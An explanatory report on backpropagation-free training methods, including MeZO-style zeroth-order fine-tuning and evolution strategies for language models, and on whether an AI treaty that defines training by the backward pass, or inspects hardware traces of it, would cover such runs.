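# Training AI without backpropagation, and what it means for a treaty that defines training by the backward pass

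## Backpropagation and what a backward-pass test would count

Backpropagation is the algorithm developers use to train almost every modern neural network, including the large language models behind AI chatbots. It calculates how a slight change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect the network's error, and the training software then adjusts those numbers to reduce the error. Researchers have also built training methods that don't use backpropagation. Some try random changes to the numbers and keep the ones that help, and others train each layer separately.

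The difference matters for proposed international agreements to regulate AI. Several would restrict the training of powerful models but let people run existing ones, so they need a definition of training that both developers and inspectors can apply. One option is to define training by the backward pass, the step that gives backpropagation its name. That definition would cover nearly all of today's large training runs, but not a strong model trained by other means.

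### One training step

A neural network turns an input into an output through successive layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights* (also called parameters), adds up the results, and applies a simple function, called the activation function, to the sums. Training changes the weights but not the rest of the network's structure.

*Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (Guo, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure on a two-layer network, and the same layout works with a single weight in each layer. Suppose the input is 2, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 3, and the correct output is 1. The activation function between the layers turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

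The *forward pass* runs the input through the network. The first layer gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the activation function leaves that at 1, and the second layer gives 3 × 1 = 3. The *loss* measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is half the squared error, here (3 − 1)² / 2 = 2.

The *backward pass* starts from the loss and works back towards the input. The output is 2 too high, which with this loss gives a slope of 2, meaning that a tiny rise in the output raises the loss by twice as much. The second layer uses this slope in two calculations. Multiplying the slope by the number that entered the layer gives 2 × 1 = 2, the slope for the second weight. Multiplying the same slope by the second weight gives 2 × 3 = 6, the slope for the output of the layer below. The activation function leaves the 6 unchanged, and multiplying it by the input gives 6 × 2 = 12, the slope for the first weight.

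The *gradient* is the list of these slopes, here 12 and 2. Each weight then moves a little way against its slope:

w ← w − λ × ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and λ, the learning rate, is a small number. With λ = 0.01 the weights become 0.38 and 2.98. A fresh forward pass now gives about 2.26, and the loss has fallen from 2 to 0.80.

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to training on large clusters of chips, divides a language model's training step into the same parts: a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimization step that updates the weights. The input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token. One step typically processes 4 to 60 million tokens.

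### What the two passes cost

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, floating-point operations such as one multiplication or one addition. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about 4, because it needs two multiplications for each one in the forward pass. In the second layer of the small network, one gave the slope for the layer's own weight and the other gave the slope passed back. In a real network, each of these is a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the same reason in its compute appendix.

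Adding the two passes gives 6 FLOP per weight per token, a rule that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used to estimate whole runs:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works through this case. The backward passes account for two thirds of the total, about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

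The rule leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that compares tokens with one another. The omitted part grows with the length of the text, but it hardly matters for most training. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, attention dominates the computation only when a text exceeds eight times the model's internal width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000.

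### Where backward passes occur

*Pretraining* trains a model from random weights on a very large body of text, with a backward pass in every step. *Post-training* adapts the pretrained model. One form of it, *fine-tuning*, usually repeats the pretraining loop, including the backward pass, on a smaller, more specialised dataset. *Inference* is the ordinary use of a model, such as answering questions or writing code. It does not change the weights and needs only forward passes, which take about 2 FLOP per weight per token.

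Reinforcement learning, another form of post-training, combines forward-only computation with backward passes. In GRPO, a common method for language models, the model writes a group of answers to each question, a scoring procedure rates them, and the software changes the weights to make the better answers more likely. Only the weight update requires a backward pass. Writing the answers is the same kind of forward computation as inference, and so is a further check in which a fixed reference copy of the model processes the same answers.

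Published estimates differ on how the arithmetic in a GRPO run divides between forward and backward passes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for generation, one for the reference copy and a full training step for the update, which comes to 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 FLOP per weight per token. *Neural Thickets* (2026) does not count generation separately and gets 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. On either count, at least half of the arithmetic is forward work. PPO, an older method, also trains a second network to predict how well an answer will score. *Neural Thickets* puts PPO at 14 FLOP, of which 8 are backward.

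A backward-pass test suits pretraining better than reinforcement learning. Most of a pretraining run consists of backward passes, while a reinforcement learning run consists largely of forward passes, which a company also runs to serve its customers. If another method replaced the remaining backward step, the reinforcement learning run would use only forward passes.

### The backward-pass test

Under a backward-pass test, a computation counts as regulated training only if it performs backward passes, meaning that it works back from a loss through every layer of the network to obtain the gradient. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. A treaty would probably also set a size threshold, and it might require that the gradient be used to change the weights, since researchers sometimes compute gradients only to study a finished model. Because the test depends on the operation rather than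 the result, two runs could produce equally capable models even though only one counts as regulated training.

A backward-pass test still has appeal for a negotiator because the backward pass is a definite operation that a program either contains or does not. "Learning" and "improvement" are much looser terms, since a company can make a chatbot more useful by giving it better instructions or a search engine, without changing its weights. Work on verification already relies on the backward pass being well defined. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists constraints that an inspector could impose when re-running parts of a declared workload. One is that training code should have the structure of gradient descent. Another is that most gradients in a run should not closely resemble each other, which assumes that the run computes gradients.

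The test can also apply before a run starts, because an inspector with access to the code can see whether it calls for backward passes. By contrast, a limit on total FLOP depends on how long the run lasts, and a limit on capability requires a model to examine. The test also leaves inference alone, which suits proposals that would restrict training but let companies keep serving their existing models. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, also frame the regulator's basic question as yes-or-no: is a monitored GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work) being used for training?

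The strongest attraction of a backward-pass test is probably its coverage. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of training methods, classifies 32 pairings of a network design with a learning rule and finds that 16 rely on gradients of a single loss for the whole network. Al Mubasher and Awad warn that these counts describe only their sample. More relevant to a treaty, they found that the largest demonstrated systems mostly use backpropagation or its close relatives, and that no alternative matches backpropagation in scalability, generality and fit with existing hardware. However, none of their four categories of learning rule covers methods that only try random changes, so the survey is better evidence about layer-by-layer training than about those methods.

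Drafters can define training more broadly, as *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty already does with the phrase "gradient-based or other search/learning methods".

### Physical traces

Backpropagation on a large model also leaves marks on the hardware, which an inspector might look for without reading any code.

One is the store of *activations*, the intermediate values from the forward pass. In the small network, the computer had to keep the number that entered each layer because the backward pass needed it. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that keeping every intermediate value would take about 84 terabytes for a model of 64 layers with a width of 8,192, on a batch of 4 million tokens. Engineers rarely keep them all. Instead they use gradient checkpointing, which saves a few values and recalculates the others during the backward pass. *Reducing Activation Recomputation*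 (2023) reports that the full version of this technique lengthens running time by 30–40%, close to the one-third increase expected from adding another forward pass (2 FLOP) to the usual 6 FLOP. Developers can therefore shrink this trace a great deal while still using ordinary backpropagation.

A second trace is data the size of the gradient, which holds one number for every weight. Hugging Face estimates that training a 7-billion-weight model in the usual number formats takes at least 112 gigabytes for the weights, gradients and optimizer state (running averages of past gradients). The gradient takes up 14 of those gigabytes, and the weights take up another 14. Of these three, inference needs only the weights.

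The most noticeable trace may be the traffic between chips. Developers spread a large training run over many copies of the model, each processing its own share of the batch, and the copies must combine their gradients before they update. Copies that answer users don't need to do this. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate a gradient of about 1.34 terabytes per step. On a test cluster of two machines, they measured traffic between the machines of about 1 gigabyte per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second during inference, roughly 100,000 times less. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested using this gap by capping the bandwidth between groups of chips at a level that lets text through but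 not gradients.

Engineers can also run backpropagation with much less traffic between machines. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin let each machine train alone for 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic dropped from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, though every step still included a backward pass. High memory use and heavy traffic result from how engineers usually run backpropagation at scale, so their absence is weak evidence that no backward passes took place.

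### Alternatives, sorted by what they do with derivatives

Training methods that avoid a backward pass through the whole network fall into three groups. Some use no derivatives (slopes of the kind the backward pass computes), some carry a derivative forward, and some keep derivatives inside a single layer.

*Zeroth-order methods* use only values of the loss or of a reward, with no derivatives. In the small network, raising the first weight from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the loss from 2 to about 2.12. Dividing the change in the loss by the change in the weight gives about 12.2, close to the true slope of 12, and takes two forward passes. Doing this one weight at a time is impractical for large models because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a million weights would require a million forward passes. Practical methods apply a small random change, a *perturbation*, to all the weights at once. This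 takes only two passes, but the estimate is much noisier. *Evolution strategies* (ES), which belong to the same group, score many perturbed copies of the model and move the weights towards the copies that did better.

*Forward gradients* do use a derivative, but the method calculates it during the forward pass. It picks a random direction in which to change the weights and finds the exact slope of the loss along that direction. Suppose both weights of the small network rise at the same rate. The first layer's output then rises by 2 per unit of change, the second layer's by 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, and the loss by 2 × 7 = 14. Multiplying this slope by the direction (1, 1) gives a gradient estimate of (14, 14). If the first weight rises while the second falls at the same rate, the slope is 10 and the estimate is (10, −10). Each estimate is inaccurate, but their average is (12, 2), the true gradient.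 *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) describes averaging over random directions as one of several ways to estimate gradients from forward computation.

*Local learning rules* give each layer its own objective, so no error signal has to come down from the layers above. In the forward-forward algorithm, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, the network makes one forward pass on correctly labelled data and another on wrongly labelled data, and each layer learns to respond differently to the two. Despite its name, the algorithm usually still uses derivatives. Guo and colleagues note that existing versions compute gradients within each layer, and Al Mubasher and Awad list it in their table as a "local-objective gradient".

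"Gradient-free" and "forward-only" are therefore different categories. A gradient-free method uses no derivatives. For the purposes of a backward-pass test, a forward-only method can use derivatives, as long as it changes the weights without a backward pass through the whole network.

| Method | Derivatives it uses | Gradient-free? | Forward-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Slopes carried back through every layer | No | No |
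| Zeroth-order methods, including ES | None | Yes | Yes |
| Forward gradients | One exact slope along a random direction, carried forward | No | Yes |
| Local learning rules | Usually slopes within a single layer | Usually not | Yes |

Adding "or gradient-free methods" to a backward-pass test would cover evolution strategies but still miss forward gradients and the usual forms of forward-forward training.

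A method can belong to more than one group. FFzero, built by Guo and colleagues, gives each layer its own objective and estimates each layer's slopes by perturbation, so it is both local and gradient-free. Other methods are borderline cases under the backward-pass test. Feedback alignment sends the error back down through the network using fixed random numbers in place of the actual weights, so the lower layers receive only an approximation of the gradient. Whether that counts as a backward pass depends on whether the definition requires the true gradient or just an error signal that travels backwards.

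## Zeroth-order fine-tuning with two forward passes

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, is a widely used way to estimate a gradient from two forward passes. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) used it to fine-tune language models with up to 66 billion weights. They called their version MeZO, for memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer, and most later work on zeroth-order fine-tuning builds on it.

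### One step

SPSA starts by drawing a random direction z, a list with one random number for each weight. It then measures the loss twice, once with the weights moved a small distance ε along z and once with them moved the same distance the other way. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2ε, is the slope of the loss along z. Multiplying z by this slope gives the gradient estimate ĝ:

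ĝ = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε × z

The estimate then takes the place of the true gradient in the usual weight update.

Spall's original version divides the slope by each random number in z instead of multiplying. The two versions give the same result if every number is +1 or −1. Malladi and colleagues draw their numbers from a normal distribution, so some are close to zero, and dividing by them would give enormous estimates.

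For example, a model with two weights, x and y, might have the loss x² + 3y², whose true gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 6). If ε is 0.01 and the random direction is (1, −1), the loss is 3.9604 at (1.01, 0.99) and 4.0404 at (0.99, 1.01), so the slope is −0.08 / 0.02 = −4 and the estimate is (−4, 4). That has the wrong sign for x. The direction (1, 1) gives a slope of 8 and an estimate of (8, 8), which has the right signs but is too large. The average of the two estimates is (2, 6), the true gradient. The remaining ±1 directions, (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), repeat these estimates because reversing the direction also reverses the sign of the slope.

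### Rebuilding the direction from a seed

For a model with 13 billion weights, z has 13 billion numbers, and storing them would double the memory that inference needs. MeZO avoids this with a property of computer-generated random numbers: a fixed formula produces them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The program can therefore throw z away and generate it again whenever it needs it. One step goes as follows:

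1. Pick a seed, generate z and add εz to the weights. Run a forward pass and record the loss.
2. Restart the generator from the same seed and subtract 2εz. Run another forward pass on the same data.
3. Restart the generator and add εz, which returns the weights to where they began.
4. Calculate the slope from the two losses, restart the generator once more, and move each weight against the slope times its number in z.

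In practice the program handles one weight matrix at a time, so the extra memory is the size of the largest matrix, which is 0.86 gigabytes for a 66-billion-weight model.

The seed trick also shows how little information MeZO gets from each step. It computes a single slope, whereas backpropagation computes one for every weight. Malladi and colleagues calculate that a complete record of a 20,000-step run, made up of one seed and 20,000 slopes, takes less than 0.1 megabytes. Anyone with the original model can reconstruct the fine-tuned one from that record without the training data or any forward passes.

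Fine-tuning OPT-13B, a 13-billion-weight model from Meta, took 26 gigabytes of memory with MeZO. With Adam, the usual optimizer for backpropagation, it took 316 gigabytes, about 12 times as much. Malladi and colleagues made this comparison without gradient checkpointing, which would have narrowed the gap.

The memory saving is also smaller against LoRA, a popular method that freezes the model and uses backpropagation to train small matrices added to it. *Sparse MeZO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports average memory use on LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, of 14.6 gigabytes for MeZO, 22.4 for LoRA and 128.2 for Adam on all the weights.

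### How wrong the estimate is

In the two-weight example, each estimate misses the true gradient by 6 on one weight and 2 on the other. The squared error is 6² + 2² = 40, and the squared length of the true gradient is also 2² + 6² = 40, so the relative squared error is 1. With random ±1 directions, the general formula is:

relative squared error = (d − 1) / n

where d is the number of weights and n is the number of random directions that go into the average. Each of the d numbers in z squares to 1, which makes the squared length of a single estimate d times that of the gradient, on average. Since the estimates are right on average, everything beyond the gradient's own squared length is error, which leaves d − 1. Averaging n independent estimates divides the error by n. For two weights and two random draws the formula gives 1/2: half the time the draws repeat the same estimate, with an error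 of 1, and half the time they cancel each other's errors completely.

The error limits how large a step the method can take. With a learning rate of 0.25, the true gradient moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0.5, −0.5) and cuts the loss from 4 to 1. The estimate (−4, 4) moves them to (2, 0) and the estimate (8, 8) moves them to (−1, −1), and both leave the loss at 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimates reduce the loss to 3.85 and 3.39, an average of 3.62, compared with 3.61 for the true gradient. A noisy estimate can therefore work if the steps are small, but the run then needs more of them.

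Malladi and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, the largest safe learning rate is n / (d + n − 1) times the rate backpropagation allows, where n is the number of directions sampled and d is the number of weights. With one direction and 13 billion weights, the steps would be 13 billion times smaller and the run correspondingly longer, making it impossible in practice to fine-tune a language model this way.

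Averaging over more directions does little to help either, since each added direction requires two more forward passes. Malladi and colleagues held the total at 10,000 forward passes and found at best marginal gains from using 4 or 16 directions per step instead of one. Evolution strategies, which average over many perturbations at each step, have been more useful for training on rewards.

### Why fine-tuning works despite the error

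In practice, fine-tuning OPT-13B took 20,000 steps with MeZO, 32 times as many as the 625 steps with Adam. Malladi and colleagues explain that the slowdown isn't larger because a wrong move does harm only in directions where the loss curves, since moving in a flat direction doesn't change the loss.

Suppose the two-weight model had another million weights with no effect on the loss. The relative squared error would rise from 1 to about a million, because every estimate would include a false slope for each extra weight. But the estimates for x and y would still be (−4, 4) or (8, 8), and the loss would fall exactly as before.

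The *effective rank* of the loss measures this. It is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. The loss x² + 3y² has curvatures of 2 and 6, so its effective rank is 8/6, or about 1.3, and adding a million weights that don't affect the loss would not change it. Malladi and colleagues prove that if the effective rank near the current weights is at most r, the slowdown compared with ordinary gradient descent grows with r/n instead of d/n.

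The proof doesn't establish that r is small for a large language model, and measuring r directly would have taken too much computation. Malladi and colleagues relied instead on earlier studies, which found that the loss of a trained network curves strongly in only a few directions and that fine-tuning can succeed while adjusting fewer than 200 numbers.

There is also indirect evidence that the number of weights doesn't determine how fast MeZO learns. Combining it with LoRA, which tunes fewer weights, made little difference to its learning speed. Liu and colleagues likewise found that restricting MeZO to a random subset of LLaMA-7B's weights hardly changed the model's average accuracy, from 76.6% to 76.9%.

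The argument assumes a model that has already learned something close to the task, which is why MeZO depends on a prompt. To classify film reviews, for example, Malladi and colleagues appended "It was" and a blank to each review, and the model had to fill the blank with "great" or "terrible". RoBERTa-large, their 350-million-weight test model, had filled in missing words throughout pretraining. MeZO reached 89.6% accuracy with the prompt but only 51.9%, about as good as guessing, without it. On two other tasks, removing the prompt lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 34.8% and from 66.7% to 19.5%.

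Better estimators sometimes work without a prompt. Seung, Lee and Ko (2025), in *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-Tuning*, left prompts out of all their experiments. On film reviews with RoBERTa-large, MeZO again scored little better than chance, at 54.8%, while their own method, LOREN, reached 86.1%. Results were poor on four harder language-understanding tasks with the 8-billion-weight Llama-3-8B, where all six zeroth-order methods they compared averaged between 61% and 64%.

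A backward-pass test would miss a MeZO run, but MeZO depends on starting from a pretrained model, whose pretraining would normally have used backpropagation.

### What MeZO achieved in 2023

The main experiment used OPT-13B on 11 tasks with 1,000 training examples each. In most of the tasks, the model chose between a few answers, and in two it wrote its own answers to questions about a passage. MeZO scored higher than Adam, or within one percentage point of it, on 7 of the 11.

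That result slightly overstates how well MeZO did. It counts the best of three versions of MeZO on each task. On two of the seven tasks, Adam scored lower than the original model had without any fine-tuning, so it was a weak baseline there. MeZO also trailed Adam by 14 points on CommitmentBank, which asks whether a text supports a statement, and by 9 points on Word-in-Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

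Malladi and colleagues also used MeZO to fine-tune OPT models with 30 and 66 billion weights. The tuned models usually did better than the untuned ones, even when the untuned ones had worked examples in their prompts, but the paper does not report Adam's accuracy at these sizes.

On time, the comparison depends on the size of the model. Multiplying the measured time per step by 20,000 steps for MeZO and 625 for Adam gives these totals on Nvidia A100 chips:

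| Model | MeZO | Adam | GPU-hours, MeZO | GPU-hours, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.5 hours on 1 GPU | 8 minutes on 1 GPU | 4.5 | 0.14 |
| OPT-13B | 15 hours on 1 GPU | 2.4 hours on 4 GPUs | 15 | 9.5 |
| OPT-30B | 33 hours on 1 GPU | 7.9 hours on 8 GPUs | 33 | 63 |

MeZO took longer than Adam from start to finish at every model size. It saved chip time only on the 30-billion-weight model, where Adam needed eight GPUs and lost time to communication between them. Malladi and colleagues caution that this advantage comes from the implementation rather than the method.

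The amount of arithmetic is more informative about the method itself. Two forward passes take about 4 FLOP per weight per token, compared with 6 for a step of backpropagation. But MeZO processed 320,000 examples over its run, counting repeats, while Adam processed 5,000, so MeZO did roughly 43 times as much arithmetic. Some of that may have been unnecessary, since 20,000 steps was a fixed budget. But MeZO's accuracy could still improve with more steps, while Adam's had mostly stopped improving.

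### Successors from 2024 to 2026

Most of MeZO's successors keep its outline and choose the random directions more carefully.

LOZO uses *low-rank* perturbations. For a weight matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, MeZO draws about 4.2 million independent random numbers. But *Enhancing Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning for Language Models with Low-Rank Structures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a few patterns of rows and columns account for most of each true gradient matrix in fine-tuning. LOZO imitates this structure by multiplying two thin matrices, so as few as 8,192 random numbers determine the whole perturbation. It also keeps one of the two matrices for 50 or 100 steps, which lets progress in one set of directions build up. On one task with OPT-66B, LOZO reached the same loss as MeZO in half as many passes through the data.

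Sparse MeZO, from Liu and colleagues, changes only the smaller weights in each layer. They arrived at this by testing how well MeZO's updates generalise. An update calculated from 16 examples lowered the loss on those examples about 90% of the time, but lowered it on 16 fresh examples only about half the time. The noise in the updates did more damage in large weights than in small ones. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Sparse MeZO reached 70% accuracy in about 5,000 steps, while MeZO took 17,500. If the same speedup held on OPT-13B, MeZO's runs would need about 9 times as many steps as Adam instead of 32 times as many.

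LOREN is *curvature-aware*, meaning it learns where the loss curves sharply and makes smaller perturbations in those directions. To reach 65% accuracy on CommitmentBank with Llama-3-8B, it needed about 1,500 forward passes, compared with 3,200 for LOZO and 5,700 for MeZO. But LOREN does more work around each pass, so LOZO was faster, taking 0.15 hours compared with 0.47 for LOREN and 0.80 for MeZO. The 65% target was low because Seung and colleagues set it at the accuracy the weakest method could reach.

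Two other methods measure more directions at each step. *FZOO* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) runs several ±1 perturbations in parallel and takes shorter steps where their losses vary more. *GRZO* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives each example in a batch its own direction. The program generates one random matrix and flips its signs differently for each example, so a batch of 16 yields 16 directions from the same two forward passes. This divides the error by at most 16, and by less when the examples' gradients disagree. For an 8-billion-weight model, the error formula would still give about 500 million, so GRZO relies on a low effective rank, as MeZO does.

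In *Dominant-Layer ZO*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) narrowed the search furthest, tuning only one layer of LLaMA2-7B and of Qwen3-8B. On average over nine benchmarks, this did better than running MeZO on the whole model, and training was up to 4.5 times faster. The best layer differed between models but not between tasks, and they could identify it before training using only forward passes. This fits the idea that only a small part of the model matters for fine-tuning.

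These methods have closed part of the gap to Adam. The table gives average scores over each study's tasks, in percent:

| Study and model | MeZO | Best successor in the study | LoRA | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, OPT-13B, 11 tasks | 68.8 | 70.6 (LOZO) | – | 72.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, LLaMA-7B, 6 tasks | 76.6 | 80.3 (Sparse MeZO) | 82.3 | 82.9 |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama3-8B, 9 tasks | 75.6 | 78.6 (GRZO) | 80.6 | 84.7 |
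| Tan and colleagues, OPT-13B, 9 tasks | 67.9 | 70.5 (GRZO) | 73.8 | 78.4 |

The remaining gap is about 2 to 8 points, depending partly on the baseline. Tan and colleagues gave every method 20,000 steps, and their Adam runs on OPT-13B did much better than those from 2023. On RTE, for instance, Adam scored 80.9%, up from 70.8%, while MeZO scored 66.1% in both studies. Against this stronger baseline, GRZO came within a point of Adam, or beat it, on only 2 of the 9 tasks. The claim that zeroth-order fine-tuning is comparable to ordinary fine-tuning on most tasks therefore looks weaker than it did in 2023, even though the methods have improved.

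Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Llama3-8B, GRZO equalled Adam at choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and it beat Adam by almost 6 points on DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic. On Word-in-Context, GRZO scored 59.8% and Adam scored 72.6%, while guessing would give about 50%.

One result that seems to favour GRZO is probably a mistake. Tan and colleagues report that GRZO beats Adam on all six tasks when RoBERTa-large is trained on 512 examples per class. But their Adam scores are identical to those Malladi and colleagues reported for 16 examples per class. Malladi and colleagues' Adam scores for 512 examples average 83.8%, higher than GRZO's 81.1%.

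Dang and colleagues make the strongest claim about speed, describing FZOO as approaching "Adam-scale speed". On RoBERTa-large, FZOO needed 18 times fewer forward passes than MeZO, which had been about 20 times slower than Adam. Across all the models they tested, it needed about 3 times fewer. Their comparison with Adam also counts a backward pass as three forward passes instead of the usual two, which makes Adam appear to use a third more compute per step. FZOO's final accuracy on RoBERTa-large was 71.4%, up from 67.4% for MeZO. Dang and colleagues report an average of 74.9% for Adam, but the six task scores they list for it average 73.1%.

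Seung et al. and Tan et al. timed zeroth-order methods against one another but not against Adam. On Llama3-8B, a GRZO step took 0.97 seconds and a MeZO step took 0.79 seconds, so GRZO finishes sooner if it cuts the number of steps by more than about a fifth relative to MeZO. It is unclear how GRZO's total running time compares with Adam's.

### Untested sizes and tasks

None of the accuracy comparisons with Adam described here used a model with more than 13 billion weights. Chen and colleagues ran LOZO on models with 30 and 66 billion weights, and Liu and colleagues ran Sparse MeZO on one with 30 billion, but they compared these only with other zeroth-order methods or with untuned models. Tan and colleagues stopped at 13 billion in their accuracy tests and list pretraining and models above 70 billion as open problems. The effective rank argument gives some reason to expect that larger models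 won't be much harder to fine-tune this way, but no one in these papers has tested this against Adam at that scale.

The range of tasks is just as narrow. Nearly all ask for a label, a choice between a few options, or a short answer about a passage. The one mathematics result is weak. Sparse MeZO brought Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to 26.6% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five possible answers each. That is only a little above the 20% that guessing would give. None of the papers tests whether zeroth-order fine-tuning can teach a model to write code, reason at length or work as an agent.

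This line of work has tested training on a reward only lightly, although zeroth-order methods seem well suited to it because they need a score, not a derivative. Malladi and colleagues tried training on accuracy instead of the usual loss. With RoBERTa-large, this lowered accuracy by less than a point on film reviews, but from 94.3% to 68.6% on sorting questions by topic.

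## Evolution strategies for post-training large language models

Evolution strategies (ES) can replace the weight update in reinforcement learning, the only step of a method such as GRPO that needs a backward pass. Many slightly altered copies of the model write answers, and the scores of those answers alone determine the update. MeZO and its successors score several points below backpropagation when trained on labelled examples. When the training signal is a reward, the gap is smaller, and ES outperforms backpropagation in some of the published comparisons.

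### The update rule

The version of ES that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) applied to language models in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* repeats four steps:

1. Make N copies of the model, where N is the population size. For each copy, draw a perturbation ε with one random number per weight, and add σε to the weights. The noise scale σ is small, typically 0.001.
2. Give every copy the same questions and average its scores into a single reward.
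3. Normalise the rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The result, Z, is positive for copies that did better than average and negative for the rest.
4. Multiply each copy's perturbation by its Z, average the products, and move the original weights a little way in that direction.

In symbols, the last step is:

w ← w + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

where α is the step size and the sum runs over all the copies. The program then discards the copies and starts again from the new weights.

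Suppose a model has two weights, the population size is 4, and each copy answers 20 questions:

| Perturbation | Correct answers | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 17 | 1.4 |
| (1, −1) | 11 | 0.2 |
| (−1, 1) | 9 | −0.2 |
| (−1, −1) | 3 | −1.4 |

The mean score is 10 and the standard deviation is 5. Averaging the products gives 0.8 for the first weight and 0.6 for the second, so with a step size of 0.01 the weights rise by 0.008 and 0.006. These increases match the scores, since copies with a higher first weight got 8 more answers right on average than copies with a lower one, and the difference for the second weight was 6.

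The update doesn't depend on the original model's own score. If the original had answered 18 questions correctly, all four copies would be worse than it, but the update would be the same. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) report in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that, in practice, every copy can score below the original model while the original keeps improving from one update to the next. Random changes to billions of weights usually do harm, but some do less harm than others, and those differences still show which directions are better.

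MeZO shifts the model's weights both ways along each random direction and subtracts one loss from the other. Qiu and colleagues shift them only one way. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found no benefit from shifting both ways. When two copies of a model, shifted in opposite directions, process the same fixed text, much of the noise in their losses cancels out in the subtraction. But when the copies write their own answers, one different word near the start can lead to a completely different solution, so their scores have little noise in common.

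### Exchanging only seeds and scores

MeZO saves memory by rebuilding its random direction from a seed, and ES does the same to reduce communication between machines. Each machine starts with an identical model. It receives a seed, generates the perturbation, scores the perturbed copy and reports its score, a single number. Once every machine has all the seeds and scores, each can regenerate all the perturbations and calculate the same update. In the example above, the machines would need to share only four seeds and the scores 17, 11, 9 and 3.

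With 30 copies, and 4 bytes for each seed and each score, the machines share 240 bytes per update, whatever the size of the model. By comparison, the gradient of a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. Each machine does some extra arithmetic, however, because it has to generate 30 random numbers per weight to rebuild the update.

Some programs send more than this minimum. In Qiu and colleagues' pseudocode, a main process calculates the new weights and the program then updates the other processes to match. In Ba and colleagues' method, every machine rebuilds the update locally, so an inspector who relies on heavy traffic between machines as a sign of training could miss the run.

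### From game-playing networks to billions of weights

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies in Berlin in the mid-1960s. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI brought them to deep learning in 2017, training networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots about as well as reinforcement learning did. They also introduced the communication scheme based on shared seeds.

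According to Qiu and colleagues, the networks in the studies that followed had at most a few million weights. Theory seemed to rule out much larger ones. In 2019, Anirudh Vemula and colleagues found that the work needed to search over weights grows with the square of their number. Researchers who tried evolutionary methods on language models therefore usually tuned only a small part of the model. One group adjusted the 325 weights of a final layer, and another tuned an adapter with up to 1,600 parameters.

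Qiu and colleagues instead perturbed every weight, in models with up to 14 billion weights. They used only 30 to 50 perturbed copies, whereas some earlier work used 10,000 or more on networks about a thousand times smaller. They suggest that so few copies may be enough because fine-tuning depends on a small number of directions, the same idea behind the effective rank argument for MeZO.

### Results with a population of 30

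The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9 (3 × 5 + 9). Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 puzzles for 500 updates and tested on 2,000 others. The table shows some of their results, in percent. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises scores differently.

| Model | Before training | Best GRPO run | Dr. GRPO | ES |
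|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES came first on all seven models tested. Every method used the same total number of scored answers. If anything, this favoured GRPO, which used additional computation for backward passes.

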